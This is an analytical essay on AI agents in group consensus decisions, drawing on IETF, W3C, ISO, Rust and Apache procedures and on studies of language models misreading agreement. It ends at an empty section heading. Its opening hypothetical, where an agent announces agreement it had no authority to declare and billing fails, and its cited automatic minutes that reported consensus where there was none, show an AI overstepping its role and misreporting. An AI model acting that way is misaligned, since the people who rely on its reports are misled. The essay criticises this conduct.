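# Whether an AI Agent Should Declare Group Consensus or Only Report Evidence of It

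## What calling consensus involves

In consensus decision-making, a group settles a question by discussion, without a vote. Standards bodies, Quaker meetings and many ordinary teams work this way. Because there is no vote count, somebody has to say that the group has agreed, and on what. That statement is a consensus call, and the person or system that makes it is the consensus caller. In most groups, the caller is the chair.

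Suppose a software team of seven has spent two days discussing in a chat channel whether to switch off an old interface to its database. Four people are in favour. One asks whether the monthly billing job still uses the interface, and nobody answers. The other two, including the team lead who normally closes such discussions, have written nothing. An AI agent that tracks the team's threads then posts, "We have agreed to switch off the old interface on Friday." On Friday an engineer from a neighbouring team reads the post and switches off the interface, and billing fails.

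The agent misread the thread by treating an unanswered question as agreement. More careful reading would have prevented that error, but there was a second problem. Nobody had given the agent the job of saying when the team was finished, yet the engineer took its sentence as permission to proceed. If the agent had instead posted "four in favour, two silent, one question about billing with no reply", the engineer would have had to ask someone whether to proceed.

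### Having consensus and declaring it

A group's consensus and its chair's declaration of consensus can each occur without the other. Much of the most explicit writing on this distinction comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) separates having consensus from coming to it and from determining it. A group has consensus when everyone, including people who would have picked another solution, is satisfied enough with the chosen one to have no specific objection left. It comes to consensus by working through the objections. One person determines whether there is consensus by reviewing the discussion and drawing a conclusion, and that person can be wrong.

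Calling consensus is like awarding a goal in football. A spectator who says that the ball crossed the line is describing what happened. When the referee awards the goal, the score changes, and even if the ball never crossed the line, the new score stands unless someone with the power to do so reverses the decision.

A declaration of consensus changes the score similarly. It closes the question. *Working Group Guidelines* (Bradner, 1998), the standing rules for the committees that draft IETF standards, lets a chair turn away input on a topic the group has already resolved if the input repeats what people knew or is too minor to disturb the decision. The declaration also permits action. An IETF document cannot advance until its working group has established rough consensus on it, and in the software team the engineer was waiting only for the words "we have agreed". The effects can reach well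 outside the group. US federal policy encourages the government to prefer consensus standards in what it buys (Nottingham, 2024, *Consensus in Internet Standards*), so a technical committee's finding of consensus can affect government purchasing.

Calling consensus also shifts the burden of argument from a proposal's supporters, who had to answer objections, to any objector, who must now give the group a reason to reconsider. How strong that reason must be depends on the body. *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026), a draft that the IETF has not adopted, would allow a group to reconsider only on genuinely new information. That would include a change in the circumstances behind the decision, but not the arrival of someone who missed the discussion. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, was less strict in the 2023 edition of its process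 rules (W3C, 2023). It let chairs treat as new information an emailed comment from a participant who could not attend the meeting, or from one who attended and chose not to speak. The chair still decided whether to reopen the decision.

A description does none of this. If the agent's sentence had been only a description, any member could have corrected a mistake in it by pointing to the billing question. A wrong declaration stays in force until someone gets it overturned, and by then people may have acted on it.

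The words "We have agreed" can describe a consensus or declare one, depending on what the speaker has authority to do, or on what readers believe about that authority. The software team had never settled whether its agent could close a discussion, so the engineer decided the question without realizing it was open.

### The IETF model

The IETF has no members. Anyone may join a mailing list and take part, so nobody could say who would be entitled to vote. Its motto, from a 1992 talk by the engineer Dave Clark, rejects "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". Rough consensus allows dissent to continue. A later, more careful interpretation adds that the group must have addressed every objection, but the rules themselves are looser.

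Bradner wrote those rules, which the IETF published as RFC 2418. They state that the dominant view in a working group should prevail, but that neither volume nor persistence makes a view dominant. A group may use a show of hands or humming, in which participants hum for the option they favour, giving the chair a sense of the room without a count. Agreement by 51 per cent of the group is not rough consensus, and 99 per cent is better than rough. RFC 2418 sets no threshold between those figures and leaves the chair to decide whether the group has reached rough consensus.

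Bradner warns that the number of messages is a poor guide to consensus on mailing lists, the setting closest to the software team's chat channel, because one or two people may be writing most of them and most subscribers do not take part in discussions. The chair has discretion over how to evaluate the level of consensus there, meaning authority to choose among several defensible answers where no rule fixes the result. The chair usually states what he or she believes the consensus to be and asks the list for comments. If the chair adds that the finding will take effect unless somebody objects within, say, two weeks, the statement becomes a provisional call.

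By 2014 Resnick thought this had gone wrong in practice. Chairs were putting every question to a hum and awarding the decision to the louder side, which amounts to voting. Resnick's essay, RFC 7282, proposes looking instead at which objections remain open. It distinguishes accommodating an objection, which means changing the proposal to meet it, from addressing it. To address an objection, the group has to hear it, understand it and reach a point where it no longer blocks the decision, whether or not the proposal changes. An objection stays open until it has been addressed, and a single open objection rules out even rough consensus.

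Two of Resnick's examples show how far this departs from counting heads. In a working group of more than a hundred, a few people warn that a protocol will congest the network and has no mechanism for backing off. Nobody answers them. A hundred others then write that the document is ready. There is no consensus, because the congestion problem is still open. (The billing question in the software team is the same case in miniature.)

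In the opposite example, half a dozen experts compare one member's elegant new algorithm with a well-understood one and choose the latter. The disappointed member recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to post messages of support. The chair asks each of them for any further information and gets no reply. Resnick holds that the chair may still find rough consensus for the experts' choice. He admits that this is probably the hardest call a chair could face and that an appeals body would have great difficulty sorting it out.

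To call consensus, the chair has to decide whether the group really considered the objection and whether the result still meets the technical requirements of the work. This takes knowledge of what the work is for and sometimes a conversation with outside experts. Neither the objector's silence nor the number of people who call the objection invalid is enough to settle it. A person who says "forget it, do what you want" has given up, but the objection remains. Resnick accepts that chairs will sometimes decide wrongly, and relies on two safeguards. The objector should get a reasoned explanation of why the group won't accommodate the concern, and the chair's finding is always open to appeal.

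(Chairs also use "consensus call" for something else, as Resnick notes: an invitation to discuss a contested point so that the group can reach agreement on it. Here the phrase always means the statement that agreement exists.)

The IETF published Resnick's essay for information only, so it changed no procedure and Bradner's rules stayed in force. The essay had the community's rough agreement as a set of principles, but it acknowledges that many practices at the time did not match them.

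Nottingham and Resnick now want to close that gap. Their text of 20 August 2026 is an individual draft, which no part of the IETF had adopted as of early December 2026. It lapses in February 2027 unless they renew it. They describe their purpose as setting out existing practice more carefully, without making new policy. That somewhat understates the draft's effect, since if the IETF approved it, it would replace Bradner's section on rough consensus and leave out three parts of it: the dominant view, the idea that a hum or a show of hands can determine consensus, and the percentages. They argue that practice has moved away from all three and that readers have found them misleading. Resnick had argued against the head counts and the percentages twelve years earlier, so the draft is better read as a fuller statement of one school of thought than as independent support for it.

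Under the draft, only the consensus caller may find that the group has reached consensus. Nobody else in the group may announce consensus, and the others should not describe the group as having it until the caller has found it. That last restriction would apply to the agent's post even if everyone had understood the post as only a description. A caller may describe the group's view informally, but that statement is more open to challenge than a formal call. Callers should also stand aside when the document or proposal is their own. The draft requires the caller to establish authority to decide the matter, sufficient support and an answer to every objection.

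Nottingham and Resnick define the consensus caller as the "person(s)" making the determination, who in a working group will be the chair or chairs. Read literally, that excludes software, but it would be a mistake to rely on this reading because nothing in the draft suggests that they were thinking about AI systems when they chose the word. They were distinguishing the chair from the other participants.

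An IETF working group is meanwhile revising all of Bradner's document, with Bradner as a co-author. The March 2026 version, *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, Schinazi and Bradner, 2026), drops the percentages and refers the reader to Resnick's essay for details. It keeps the dominant view and the show of hands, which Nottingham and Resnick would remove. The people rewriting the rules therefore disagree about how to describe rough consensus, and each text would give a different test to program into an agent. But every version leaves it to the chair to determine whether the group has reached consensus.

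### How other bodies define consensus

Other bodies set different thresholds for consensus, and a variation on the software team example shows how they differ. Suppose this time that the discussion went properly. The colleague who raised the billing job explains the problem. The others understand it and agree that it is real, but conclude that keeping the old interface would do more harm. The colleague is not persuaded and says so.

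Under the Nottingham and Resnick draft, the chair may declare rough consensus despite a well-founded objection if the group has weighed the objection against the alternatives and found the alternatives worse.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define consensus in their shared rules as general agreement without "sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also try to take account of all views and reconcile conflicting arguments. European law on standards uses nearly the same words and adds that consensus does not imply unanimity. Nottingham and Resnick concede that a body applying this definition to an objection like the colleague's would find no consensus. That seems right if the colleague speaks for an important part of the interests concerned.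 Somebody has to judge whether the colleague does, whether the issue is substantial and whether the opposition is sustained. The last judgment is needed even when a partner organisation declines to give a document its full backing, because under the 2026 ISO/IEC directives committees should not assume that the refusal amounts to sustained opposition.

W3C's definition, in the 2023 edition, was tighter. Consensus required that a substantial number of the eligible people support the decision and that nobody at all sustain an objection. People could abstain, and silence counted as abstention. One colleague holding out therefore meant that there was no consensus, and W3C's word for that situation was dissent. The work did not have to stop. A chair who believed that the group had duly considered the dissenters' concerns, as far as was reasonable, could record a decision anyway, and the dissenter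 could lodge a formal objection against it. (A new edition of the rules replaced this one on 18 August 2025, as W3C (2025) announced.)

Nottingham calls W3C's definition stricter and more mechanical than the IETF's, and worries that a group which treats any dissent as a failure of consensus will learn to avoid dissent. Automating the call would still require judgement, some of which has moved to other decisions. The W3C chair no longer decides whether the group may override an objection and still claim consensus, but must decide whether to go ahead without consensus. The chair must also tell a sustained objection from ordinary disagreement, since W3C recognised that people may disagree with a decision and still be willing to accept it. If participants disputed whether consensus existed, the chair made the final decision.

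The caller has far less to decide under unanimous consent, a parliamentary procedure. The chair asks whether anyone objects to a proposed action, pauses, and treats silence as approval. Any voting member has the right to force a formal vote by objecting, as Wilson (2014) explains in *Unanimous Consent*. A member may object without opposing the action, simply because they think it wise to vote, according to *Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual, which Michigan State University Extension reproduces in *Unanimous consent*. In the software team, the colleague would say "I object", the team would vote, and the proposal would probably pass.

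The chair does not need to understand or weigh the objection. The manual passage in NDSU's *Adoption of a Motion or Action Without a Motion* (2005) bases the procedure on the principle that procedural rules exist to protect the minority and can be relaxed when there is no minority to protect. The same passage sometimes allows the chair to assume consent that is already apparent. That is safe enough in a meeting room, where a member who disagrees can speak up within seconds, but in a chat channel that member may be asleep.

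In a Quaker business meeting, a clerk listens to the discussion and, on judging that the meeting has reached unity, writes the "sense of the meeting" in a minute, which those present accept or ask the clerk to change. There is no fallback vote and no required proportion. A member may disagree and still let the matter go forward, but if the colleague with the billing problem could not do that, many clerks would postpone the question to another day. Resnick credits a book on this practice, Michael Sheeran's *Beyond Majority Rule* (1983), with inspiring some of the thinking in the IETF essay. Like the IETF chair, the clerk has to judge whether someone who stops objecting is reconciled to the decision or just tired.

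Discretion in calling consensus rises to some extent with the amount of dissent a body allows. Unanimous consent allows no objection, so the chair has almost nothing to decide. The IETF lets a group proceed over a well-founded objection, so someone has to decide which objections the group may override. But a Quaker clerk uses a great deal of judgement even though the practice leaves little room for unresolved dissent. A team that brings an agent into its discussions should therefore ask both how much objection a decision can survive and how much the finding of consensus depends on somebody's reading of the people involved. An agent that could safely run unanimous consent in a live meeting might be unfit to find rough consensus on a mailing list.

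### Declaring and reporting

An agent that takes part in all this could have either of two roles.

An agent declares consensus when it makes a consensus call that takes effect unless someone overturns it. If the software team had given its agent this role, the post about Friday would have been a decision. The engineer would have been right to act on it, and the colleague with the billing question would have had to appeal by asking another person or body to review the call and perhaps reverse it.

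Reporting means setting out the evidence of support and objection without saying whether consensus exists. A report on the same thread would list who favours switching off the interface and who has said nothing, state the billing question, and note that no one has answered it. However long the report is, the discussion stays open until the chair reads it and decides whether to call consensus.

Taking minutes is neither declaring consensus nor reporting evidence of it. An agent that writes "the team lead declared consensus on Tuesday" is recording a call that a person has already made, and the record only has to be accurate. Hedged verdicts are harder to classify because they sound like observations. An agent might modestly end a summary with "It looks as though everyone is on board," but that answers whether the group agrees, which a report leaves to the chair. An engineer waiting for permission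 will probably read it as a yes.

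## Which parts of a consensus call a rule can settle

A program can establish from the record when a proposal went out, who replied and what they wrote. It is harder to establish whether a reply dealt with the problem, and whether the group should go ahead anyway may have no single right answer. A consensus call depends on all of this, so a team that wants to automate part of the call must first divide it into steps. Nottingham and Resnick describe the steps in enough detail to do so.

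### The steps of a call

The draft requires authority, support and answered objections. Notice matters too, because silence can count as assent only if people had adequate notice and time to respond. An objection stops blocking the decision if the group accommodates it, the objector retracts it, or the caller rules on it. The caller can rule that the objection does not bear on the merits, or that it identifies a real problem but the alternatives are worse.

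The table sorts each step into three categories: facts, which anyone can check against the record; interpretation, which means working out what people meant; and discretion. The draft itself does not sort them this way. Asking the writer will often settle a question of interpretation, but not one of discretion.

| Step | Fact | Interpretation | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | What the charter and earlier decisions contain | Whether the question falls within them | Whether an unusual case escapes a wider principle |
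| Notice | When the proposal went out, and to whom | Whether readers could tell what the group was about to decide | Whether they had enough time, if no rule fixes it |
| Support | Who wrote in favour, and of which version | Whether a lukewarm message is support | How much support this question needs |
| Objection accommodated | Whether the text changed, and whether the objector accepted it | Whether the change meets the objection, if the objector has not replied | Usually none |
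| Objection retracted | Whether the objector wrote that they withdraw it | Whether someone who stopped arguing has withdrawn | Whether to pursue a problem that its author has dropped |
| Caller's ruling | Whether anyone replied, and which alternatives the group discussed | Whether the group understood the objection | Whether the objection matters, and whether the alternatives are worse |

A group can remove some of the discretion from a consensus call by agreeing on a rule in advance. Whether a discussion has had "enough time" is a matter of discretion until the group defines it as ten days, after which anyone can check the dates. Sometimes ten days will be too short, and the discussion will still close under the rule.

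A program can read a group's charter, but that may not settle whether the group has authority over a question, because no charter lists every question that a group may have to decide. Nottingham and Resnick call establishing authority "a necessarily interpretive act". Wider decisions can also bind a group. For example, an IETF working group cannot set aside the IETF's strong guidance on controlling network congestion by local agreement. The group may decide that its protocol will only ever run where the guidance does not apply, but that is a prediction about how people will use the protocol, and the draft warns that such assumptions have often proved wrong.

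Support is also hard to reduce to a number. The caller has to find substantial support among the people who engaged with the question. In the draft, what counts as a "significant" or "small" number of supporters depends on context, and the caller should consider how many people have been active in the discussion, how long they have had and how likely objections are. Three messages in favour might be enough for a routine question about file names but far too few for a disputed one about security. A team could agree on a minimum of five supporters, which an agent could check, but the same minimum would then apply to both questions.

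Nottingham and Resnick nevertheless write that only one way of addressing an objection requires the caller's judgement, which is for the caller to rule on it. Their remarks on authority and support make clear that they don't think the rest of the call is mechanical, so using that sentence alone as a specification for an agent would be a mistake. Even as a claim about objections alone, it is doubtful.

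### Twelve members and four loose ends

Suppose twelve people maintain a backup program, and one of them proposes that the next release should encrypt every backup by default. Eight write in favour. That leaves four:

- A objects that some users have machines too old for encryption. The proposer adds a setting that turns it off, and A accepts the new text.
- B objects that anyone who loses the key will lose the backup. Nobody replies.
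- C objects that encryption will make the nightly backup too slow. Two members doubt it, but nobody measures anything. After a week of this C writes, "do what you want".
- D is silent.

Counting heads gives eight of twelve in favour, or 67 per cent. A has since accepted the revised text, which makes it nine, or 75 per cent. If "do what you want" and silence also count as agreement, the figure rises to eleven, or 92 per cent. Somebody therefore has to interpret three people's positions before there is a figure to compare with a threshold. None of these figures depends on whether B got an answer.

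Under the issue-based test, the group does not have rough consensus while B's objection is open. This is true whatever the other eleven think, so somebody should answer B.

An agent that followed the draft's wording literally could miss B's objection. The draft defines an objection as feedback that someone raises against a decision and maintains after the group and the editors have responded. Nobody has responded to B, so by that definition B has not objected yet, and a group could avoid objections altogether by ignoring them. Nottingham and Resnick cannot have meant that, since they require the group to hear and understand objections. A programmer would have to close this gap in the wording, though a human chair would probably never notice it.

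A's objection is easy to settle because A accepted the change in writing. But the eight supporters had backed a version without the new setting. The draft tells the caller to check support again after a change, and to keep checking support and objections until the proposal passes on both. An agent could help by tracking who supported which version.

Two texts that share an author treat C's message differently. Under the 2026 draft, an objection counts as retracted if the objector "declines to press it further", and C has plainly done that. In 2014, Resnick used almost the same words as C's to illustrate capitulation, which leaves the objection open. The draft does give C some protection. Failing to repeat an objection does not withdraw it, the caller has to ask people who disagreed whether they can live with the outcome, and the caller may not wear objectors down by repeating the call. But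 to apply these rules, the caller has to distinguish someone who has let a point go from someone who has gone quiet or given up in disgust. Retraction therefore needs judgement too, except where the objector says clearly that the objection is withdrawn and why.

A member can clearly withdraw an objection even though the problem behind it remains. Resnick describes "horse-trading", in which two members each agree to stop objecting to the other's proposal. The record then contains two withdrawals and no open objections, and the group adopts both proposals without fixing either problem.

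The draft allows a caller to treat silence as assent only if nobody has contested the proposal. Three people contested this one, so D's silence counts neither for nor against it.

Suppose instead that somebody answers B by saying that the program will print a recovery key during installation, which the user can keep in a drawer. B replies that people who lose one key will lose the other. The count is the same as before, but the chair may now be able to find rough consensus by ruling that B has identified a real problem and that the alternatives are worse, because without encryption anyone who steals the disk can read the backups.

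The draft requires the chair to explain a ruling like this and to name the alternatives the group weighed, which always include leaving out the disputed element and deferring the decision. An agent could check that the group discussed those alternatives, but it could not look up whether a lost backup is worse than a stolen one. The ruling is a matter of discretion, because a second chair could decide that B's objection still stood without misreading anything. Once B's objection is set aside, the result depends on C. Under the draft the chair can probably go ahead, though under Resnick's earlier account somebody should first find out how slow the backups would be.

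As an exception to the duty to give reasons, a caller may set aside an objection that is trivial, off-topic, poorly described or already answered, without further discussion or an explanation in the declaration. Sorting objections this way takes judgment, although it looks like clerical work and would be a tempting first job for an agent. B and the rest of the group disagree about whether the objection has already been answered, and an agent that decided this would be using the caller's discretion where it leaves the least record.

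### Why a threshold on counts fails

Resnick makes the same point with two larger cases. A hundred supporters do not have rough consensus while five people's objection about congestion goes unanswered. Five experts, however, may have rough consensus even when a hundred people have been recruited to oppose them.

A rule that declares consensus whenever the share in favour reaches some threshold cannot decide both the congestion case and the recruits' case correctly. The congestion case has no consensus even though about 95 per cent are in favour, so the threshold must be above 95 per cent. In the recruits' case there is consensus with about 5 per cent in favour, which requires a threshold of 5 per cent or lower.

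A more sophisticated formula would not help if it used only the counts. The backup group has no consensus before anyone answers B's objection, but it may have one afterwards, even with the same people on each side. The formula would give the same result both times because the counts don't show whether the group dealt with the objection.

Resnick made these cases up, and he calls the recruits' case degenerate. He also concedes that counting heads may give a good guess at what the rough consensus will be. These points reasonably support using a count as a hint. Using it as a test has a particular weakness, because its mistakes fall on small minorities with a point that nobody has answered, and protecting those people is a large part of why groups use consensus.

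Counts work better for setting a minimum level of support. If hardly anyone supports a proposal, the group is not ready to adopt it, even if nobody objects. Resnick calls it absurd to declare consensus on something that people merely don't mind. But someone still has to decide whom to count. The draft looks for support among people who have engaged with the question. Five supporters are hardly substantial support if the hundred recruits have engaged, but they may be enough if pasting in a prepared message is not engagement. Somebody has to read the messages to decide whether the recruits have engaged.

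### Rust's rfcbot

Software already announces the outcome of group decisions without reading anyone's arguments. The teams that develop the programming language Rust decide major changes through written proposals called RFCs (requests for comments), which they discuss on the code-hosting site GitHub. A program called rfcbot tracks who has approved each proposal.

The Rust lang team, which designs the language, sets out its current rules in *FCP decisions*, which it revised in April 2026. A team member or an official advisor starts the process by typing a command, and a bot posts a list with a box for each member to tick. When enough members have ticked their boxes, the proposal enters its final comment period, or FCP. If nobody has raised a concern by the end of that period, the decision is final, and reversing it takes another FCP.

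"Enough" means all the members but two, according to *Navigating the RFC Process* (2025), a talk by a member of the team behind Rust's package manager. The comment period lasts ten days, as the Rust compiler team's *Proposals, Approvals and Stabilization* explains. (Anyone copying the system should be careful with old instructions. *rfcbot*, an earlier guide to the bot, has a period of one week that begins only after everybody has signed off.)

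The Rust Project's *Leadership Council*, the rulebook of the body that coordinates the project's teams, uses the same numbers and explains why. The council asks members whether they object, because asking whether they agree had allowed "pocket vetoes", in which someone read a proposal but neither approved it nor explained what was wrong. Two sign-offs can be missing because the members are volunteers, on the assumption that those two have had time to object.

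To stop a decision, a member of the language team or an advisor types a command followed by a name for the concern. The decision cannot become final until somebody resolves the concern. The bot records that the concern exists but does not assess whether it is sensible or whether anyone has answered it.

If the backup group used this system, it would need ten sign-offs out of twelve. The eight supporters and A tick their boxes, and C reluctantly provides the tenth sign-off. The rule allows the remaining two, B and D, not to sign. The bot then applies its rule correctly whichever way B entered the objection about lost keys. If B wrote it as an ordinary comment, the bot starts the comment period, and ten days later the group has approved encryption with the objection still unanswered. If B put the same words under the concern command, the decision stops.

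When the group has answered B and B is still unpersuaded, the language team's rules leave the decision to people. Anybody can propose a resolution of the concern. It has to summarise the concern well enough for B to confirm that the writer understood it, describe any changes to the proposal and explain the reasoning. The team then holds a separate FCP on the resolution. B can block that too, but only if B is a full member and another full member seconds the block. If nobody seconds it within a reasonable time, B has to withdraw it, but can first ask for a meeting to argue the case. If the resolution changes the original proposal, the original FCP starts again so that people can review the new text.

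The rule replaces "is B's objection outweighed?" with "will any other member support B?", which a bot could check. The result can differ from Resnick's, because B would lose if B were right but alone. Even then, the team cannot ignore B, because somebody has to write down B's concern and why the group is going ahead. There is little evidence so far about how well this works, because the rule is less than a year old and the team never put an earlier requirement for seconds into practice.

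Other Rust teams leave more to the judgment of particular people. On the compiler team, experts in the area usually decide whether a concern is unresolved, and the team's leads make the final call if the experts cannot. Neither team gives that decision to the bot.

The Leadership Council also has a useful rule for cases like C's. When a representative withdraws an objection, or consents without fully agreeing, the council should schedule a review of the decision, or bring forward a planned one, and find a way to measure the concern. In the backup group, that would mean accepting C's "do what you want" for now and measuring how long the nightly backups take after the release, so nobody would have to guess how C felt.

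### Lazy consensus and provisional calls

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, has a procedure called "lazy consensus" that needs almost no software. Someone announces on a public mailing list what they intend to do and waits, usually for 72 hours. If nobody objects, they go ahead. Anyone who objects should give a legitimate reason and be open to discussing alternatives.

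The announcement is a provisional call. The Rust compiler team uses a similar procedure for medium-sized changes, and a timer could run either one. When a second team member endorses a proposal, the team tentatively accepts it for ten days. Any concern blocks the proposal, and the countdown starts again once the team has resolved every concern.

Apache adopted its rules partly to do without a moderator's judgement. *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* (bimargulies, 2010), a post on the foundation's blog, explains that in a meeting a moderator might judge whether enough people favour a decision. Apache projects decide by mailing list, so they ask for explicit votes on important and hard-to-reverse decisions, and a set number of positive votes replaces the moderator's judgement. Projects use lazy consensus for routine decisions they can undo, and some let people make the change first and remove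 it if anyone objects.

That last practice helps explain why such a crude rule can work. If a project can undo a change in an afternoon, missing an objection wastes only an afternoon. Similarly, in *Decision making*, the Rust language team's preferred default is to let one person, the "champion", make any reversible decision. Others can raise concerns without blocking the decision, and any team member can turn the matter into a full FCP. The team adds that a champion's decision does not represent its consensus.

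An objection window is much less useful once people have started to disagree. Suppose an agent posts in the backup group, "Unless anyone objects by Friday, we have consensus on encryption," when B has already objected. If B says nothing more before Friday, the objection is still unresolved, and the agent has only given B a deadline for repeating it. A provisional call on a contested question therefore has to account for objections people made before the window opened.

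Resnick suggests that a chair who thinks the group has answered the only objection should name the objection and the person who made it, say that the group has answered it, and find rough consensus unless a different objection comes in. Simply announcing that "it sounds like" there is rough consensus would be slipshod. In the backup group, the chair might write that the only objection was B's, about lost keys, and that the printed recovery key answers it. C, or anybody else, could then point out that the chair has forgotten the slow backups, an omission that a bare announcement would not have revealed.

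### Where fixed rules work and where they fail

Under the Rust and Apache rules, neither the software nor the timer has to interpret what anybody meant. An objector who types a command has already identified the message as an objection. Members also know beforehand that silence will count and how to prevent that, whereas the software team whose billing system failed had never agreed on such a rule. Whether prior agreement would also justify handing over discretion is a separate question. Finally, a person can stop the timer before the decision takes effect without first proving that the software is wrong.

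Some rules that look just as mechanical still require judgment. Under *Review & Approval*, the rules of the Open Mobile Alliance, a standards body, a contribution can go in once at least three reviewers agree and there is no sustained objection. A program can count the reviewers, but someone still has to decide whether an objection is sustained. At the Apache Software Foundation, a single negative vote on a code change is a veto that nobody can override, but it is invalid unless it comes with a technical justification showing why the change is bad. A program could confirm that the voter wrote something, but someone who understands the code has to decide whether it amounts to a justification.

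These systems are weakest in how they treat silence, because they cannot distinguish a member who has read the proposal and is content from one who has not opened the message. Apache OpenOffice acknowledges that its version of lazy consensus requires everyone who cares about the project to follow its activity as it happens. It recommends extending the 72-hour window when it runs into a weekend.

Rust's developers found that ten days could also be too short. *PSA*, a thread on their forum, concerns a change that let proposals advance without a sign-off from every member. One member complained that decisions now went through before they had filtered their email. Another wrote that about 80 GitHub issues they were tagged in got updates every day, and that most days they did not bother to scan them. A proposal this member had wanted to challenge had gone through that morning. These few complaints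 don't show how often members missed decisions, but they came from the people whose silence the rule was counting.

The old rule had a different fault: because every member had to sign off, one busy person could hold up a proposal indefinitely. Chasing that person was a thankless job, but it ensured that they were reminded. One participant in the thread wanted a deadline with automatic reminders instead. An agent could send those without any authority to call consensus. However, a member who stays silent after a reminder has not thereby agreed, and a ticked box doesn't prove that anyone read the proposal.

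Fixed rules also miss objections that people make outside the form, such as B's ordinary comment. The colleague's question about the monthly billing job is a harder case, because the colleague may not have thought of it as an objection. Only members and advisors can register a blocking concern with the Rust language team, so an outside user who spots a serious flaw has no command for raising it. The team's rules tell members to engage with new points before they finalise a decision, particularly points from people who cannot raise formal concerns, but the bot does not enforce this. Resnick goes further and holds that a substantive issue needs an answer even if the person who raised it was never active in the group and has since disappeared.

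A language model can read ordinary comments, so it could catch some of what the form misses, though it may misread some comments. An agent that found B's remark about lost keys could ask B whether to register it as a concern, instead of deciding for itself what the remark means. If B says yes, the group's existing rule stops the clock. If the agent has misunderstood, B says no and loses a few seconds. The agent can't ask the user who has disappeared, so it would have to show that comment to a person who can judge whether it needs an answer.

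## How accurately language models read agreement and objection

Eric Rescorla, a regular IETF participant, built a system that uses a language model to write minutes of IETF meetings, because volunteers dislike taking minutes and often do it badly. The system passes the automatic transcript of each session to the model and publishes the result. The minutes have been public since October 2025 and now cover about five years of past meetings as well as new ones.

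In *I automatically generated minutes for five years of IETF meetings*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, Rescorla calls the minutes pretty good but far from perfect. The model misspells people's names, sometimes attributes remarks to the wrong speaker, and garbles technical terms. It also misstates the results of discussions, for instance by reporting consensus where there was none, even though the prompt states that the IETF does not judge consensus in meetings.

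Attribution errors matter too. If the backup group had met in person and the minutes had credited B's worry about lost keys to the proposer, a chair reading them would have had no reason to go back to B. Better input would prevent some of these errors. The IETF's transcripts do not record which microphone a remark came through, whereas a chat channel names the author of every message. Even with correct attribution, a model can misjudge whether someone agreed.

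Rescorla's post shows that a model can invent consensus in a real meeting, but it doesn't give a rate for any of these errors. One user, Chris Lemmons, took notes by hand at a session and compared them with the automatic minutes. Lemmons found that the model had slightly mischaracterised some conversations, though no worse than a human does. The model and Lemmons had made different mistakes, so the automatic minutes were useful for correcting Lemmons's notes.

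Phillip Hallam-Baker (2025) raised a more basic doubt in the same email thread, in *Re: PSA: Automatic Minutes Generation*. Exchanges at the microphone often start with a hazy question and a hazy answer, and the speakers gradually reach a common understanding. The minutes should contain that understanding, and Hallam-Baker was sceptical that a model could capture it accurately. The transcript may not state it, in which case the model has to infer it from how the questions change. The model also has to notice when a questioner has sat down without being satisfied.

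### Detecting agreement in simulated debates

Heller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Finding Common Ground* that language models can reliably detect agreement, even in nuanced debates, but their experiments support a narrower claim. They tested six models, all now several generations old, starting with stance detection, which means deciding whether a text is for or against a proposition. On 1,355 claims from Wikipedia articles, each paired with a clearly worded topic, the best model was right 93 per cent of the time. On 676 short posts from online debates, which came with little context, the best model was right 67 per cent of the time. Only two of those posts were neutral, so the test gives almost no information about how models handle lukewarm messages.

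Calling consensus also requires more than identifying each person's stance. A model can correctly classify B's comment as opposed to encryption without identifying whether anyone answered it.

Heller and colleagues then simulated a decision conference, a facilitated meeting at which experts try to agree on a recommendation. Two agents debated drug policy, and a third, the judge agent, decided after each round whether they had agreed or should continue. ChatGPT 4 graded five of these decisions for each of the six models, and gave all five of its own ten out of ten. The grades covered the format of the answer as well as its correctness, so a low grade might only mean that a model had used the wrong words to signal agreement. The study had no reference answers to check the grades against.

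The most informative result is a transcript of a run without the judge agent. The moderator, also a language model, asks for criteria for assessing drug policy. The first participant proposes five. The second endorses the general approach and adds others, including the effect on human rights. The moderator then announces that they agree on the criteria and moves on, although the first participant has not responded to the additions. When Heller and colleagues added the judge agent, it asked for another round, and the participants covered a topic they had missed. This was a single debate, but it suggests that an agent responsible for keeping a meeting moving should not also decide when the participants have agreed.

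### Simulated groups agree too often

A team could ask a model to predict where the group will end up without showing it the transcript. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this approach by simulating 100 small human groups that had worked on the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. For each group, Shao created one agent per participant, gave it the participant's answer from before the discussion, and let the agents talk. The agents all ran on one DeepSeek model, in either chat or reasoning mode.

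The agents agreed far more often than the people did. Of the 45 human groups in which every member posted, 51.1 per cent ended with identical answers, compared with 85.2 per cent of the matching agent groups in chat mode and 95.6 per cent in reasoning mode. A second comparison, using the answers people submitted in 98 groups, gave almost the same gaps.

The agents' agreement also did not indicate whether they were right. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, so that the agents could not recall the well-known solution, nearly all the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, but 74 per cent of groups agreed on a wrong answer.

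These results are evidence against letting an agent fill in what silent members would probably have said. About a fifth of the human participants never posted, whereas the agents almost always spoke. The results don't measure how well a model reads a transcript, because the agents never saw the human discussions. The direction of the error may depend on the question. In a small classroom discussion about ethics, with five groups and no correct answer, the simulated participants were more stubborn in their opinions than the students were.

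*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) tested language models against records of how experts labelled pieces of text independently and which labels they agreed on after discussion. A simulated discussion that started from the experts' independent labels reproduced only about half of their joint decisions. Without those labels, GPT-4o matched the experts' consensus on about 40 per cent of 825 utterances. Giving the model a description of each expert made little difference, and the answers depended more on which model was used than on which expert it was imitating.

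With or without simulation, the measured rate of consensus can depend on whose choices are counted. Shao found that 24.0 per cent of human groups were in full agreement when every member's last recorded choice was counted, including the choices of people who never spoke. The figure rose to 57.0 per cent when only members who had posted were counted. The groups and their discussions were the same, so at least 33 of the 100 groups must switch from "no consensus" to "consensus" under the second definition. An agent that applied one definition perfectly would score at most 67 per cent against the other.

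(Identical answers are also a crude stand-in for consensus as the IETF understands it, since people can accept a decision that they would not have chosen.)

### Wikipedia debates that end without consensus

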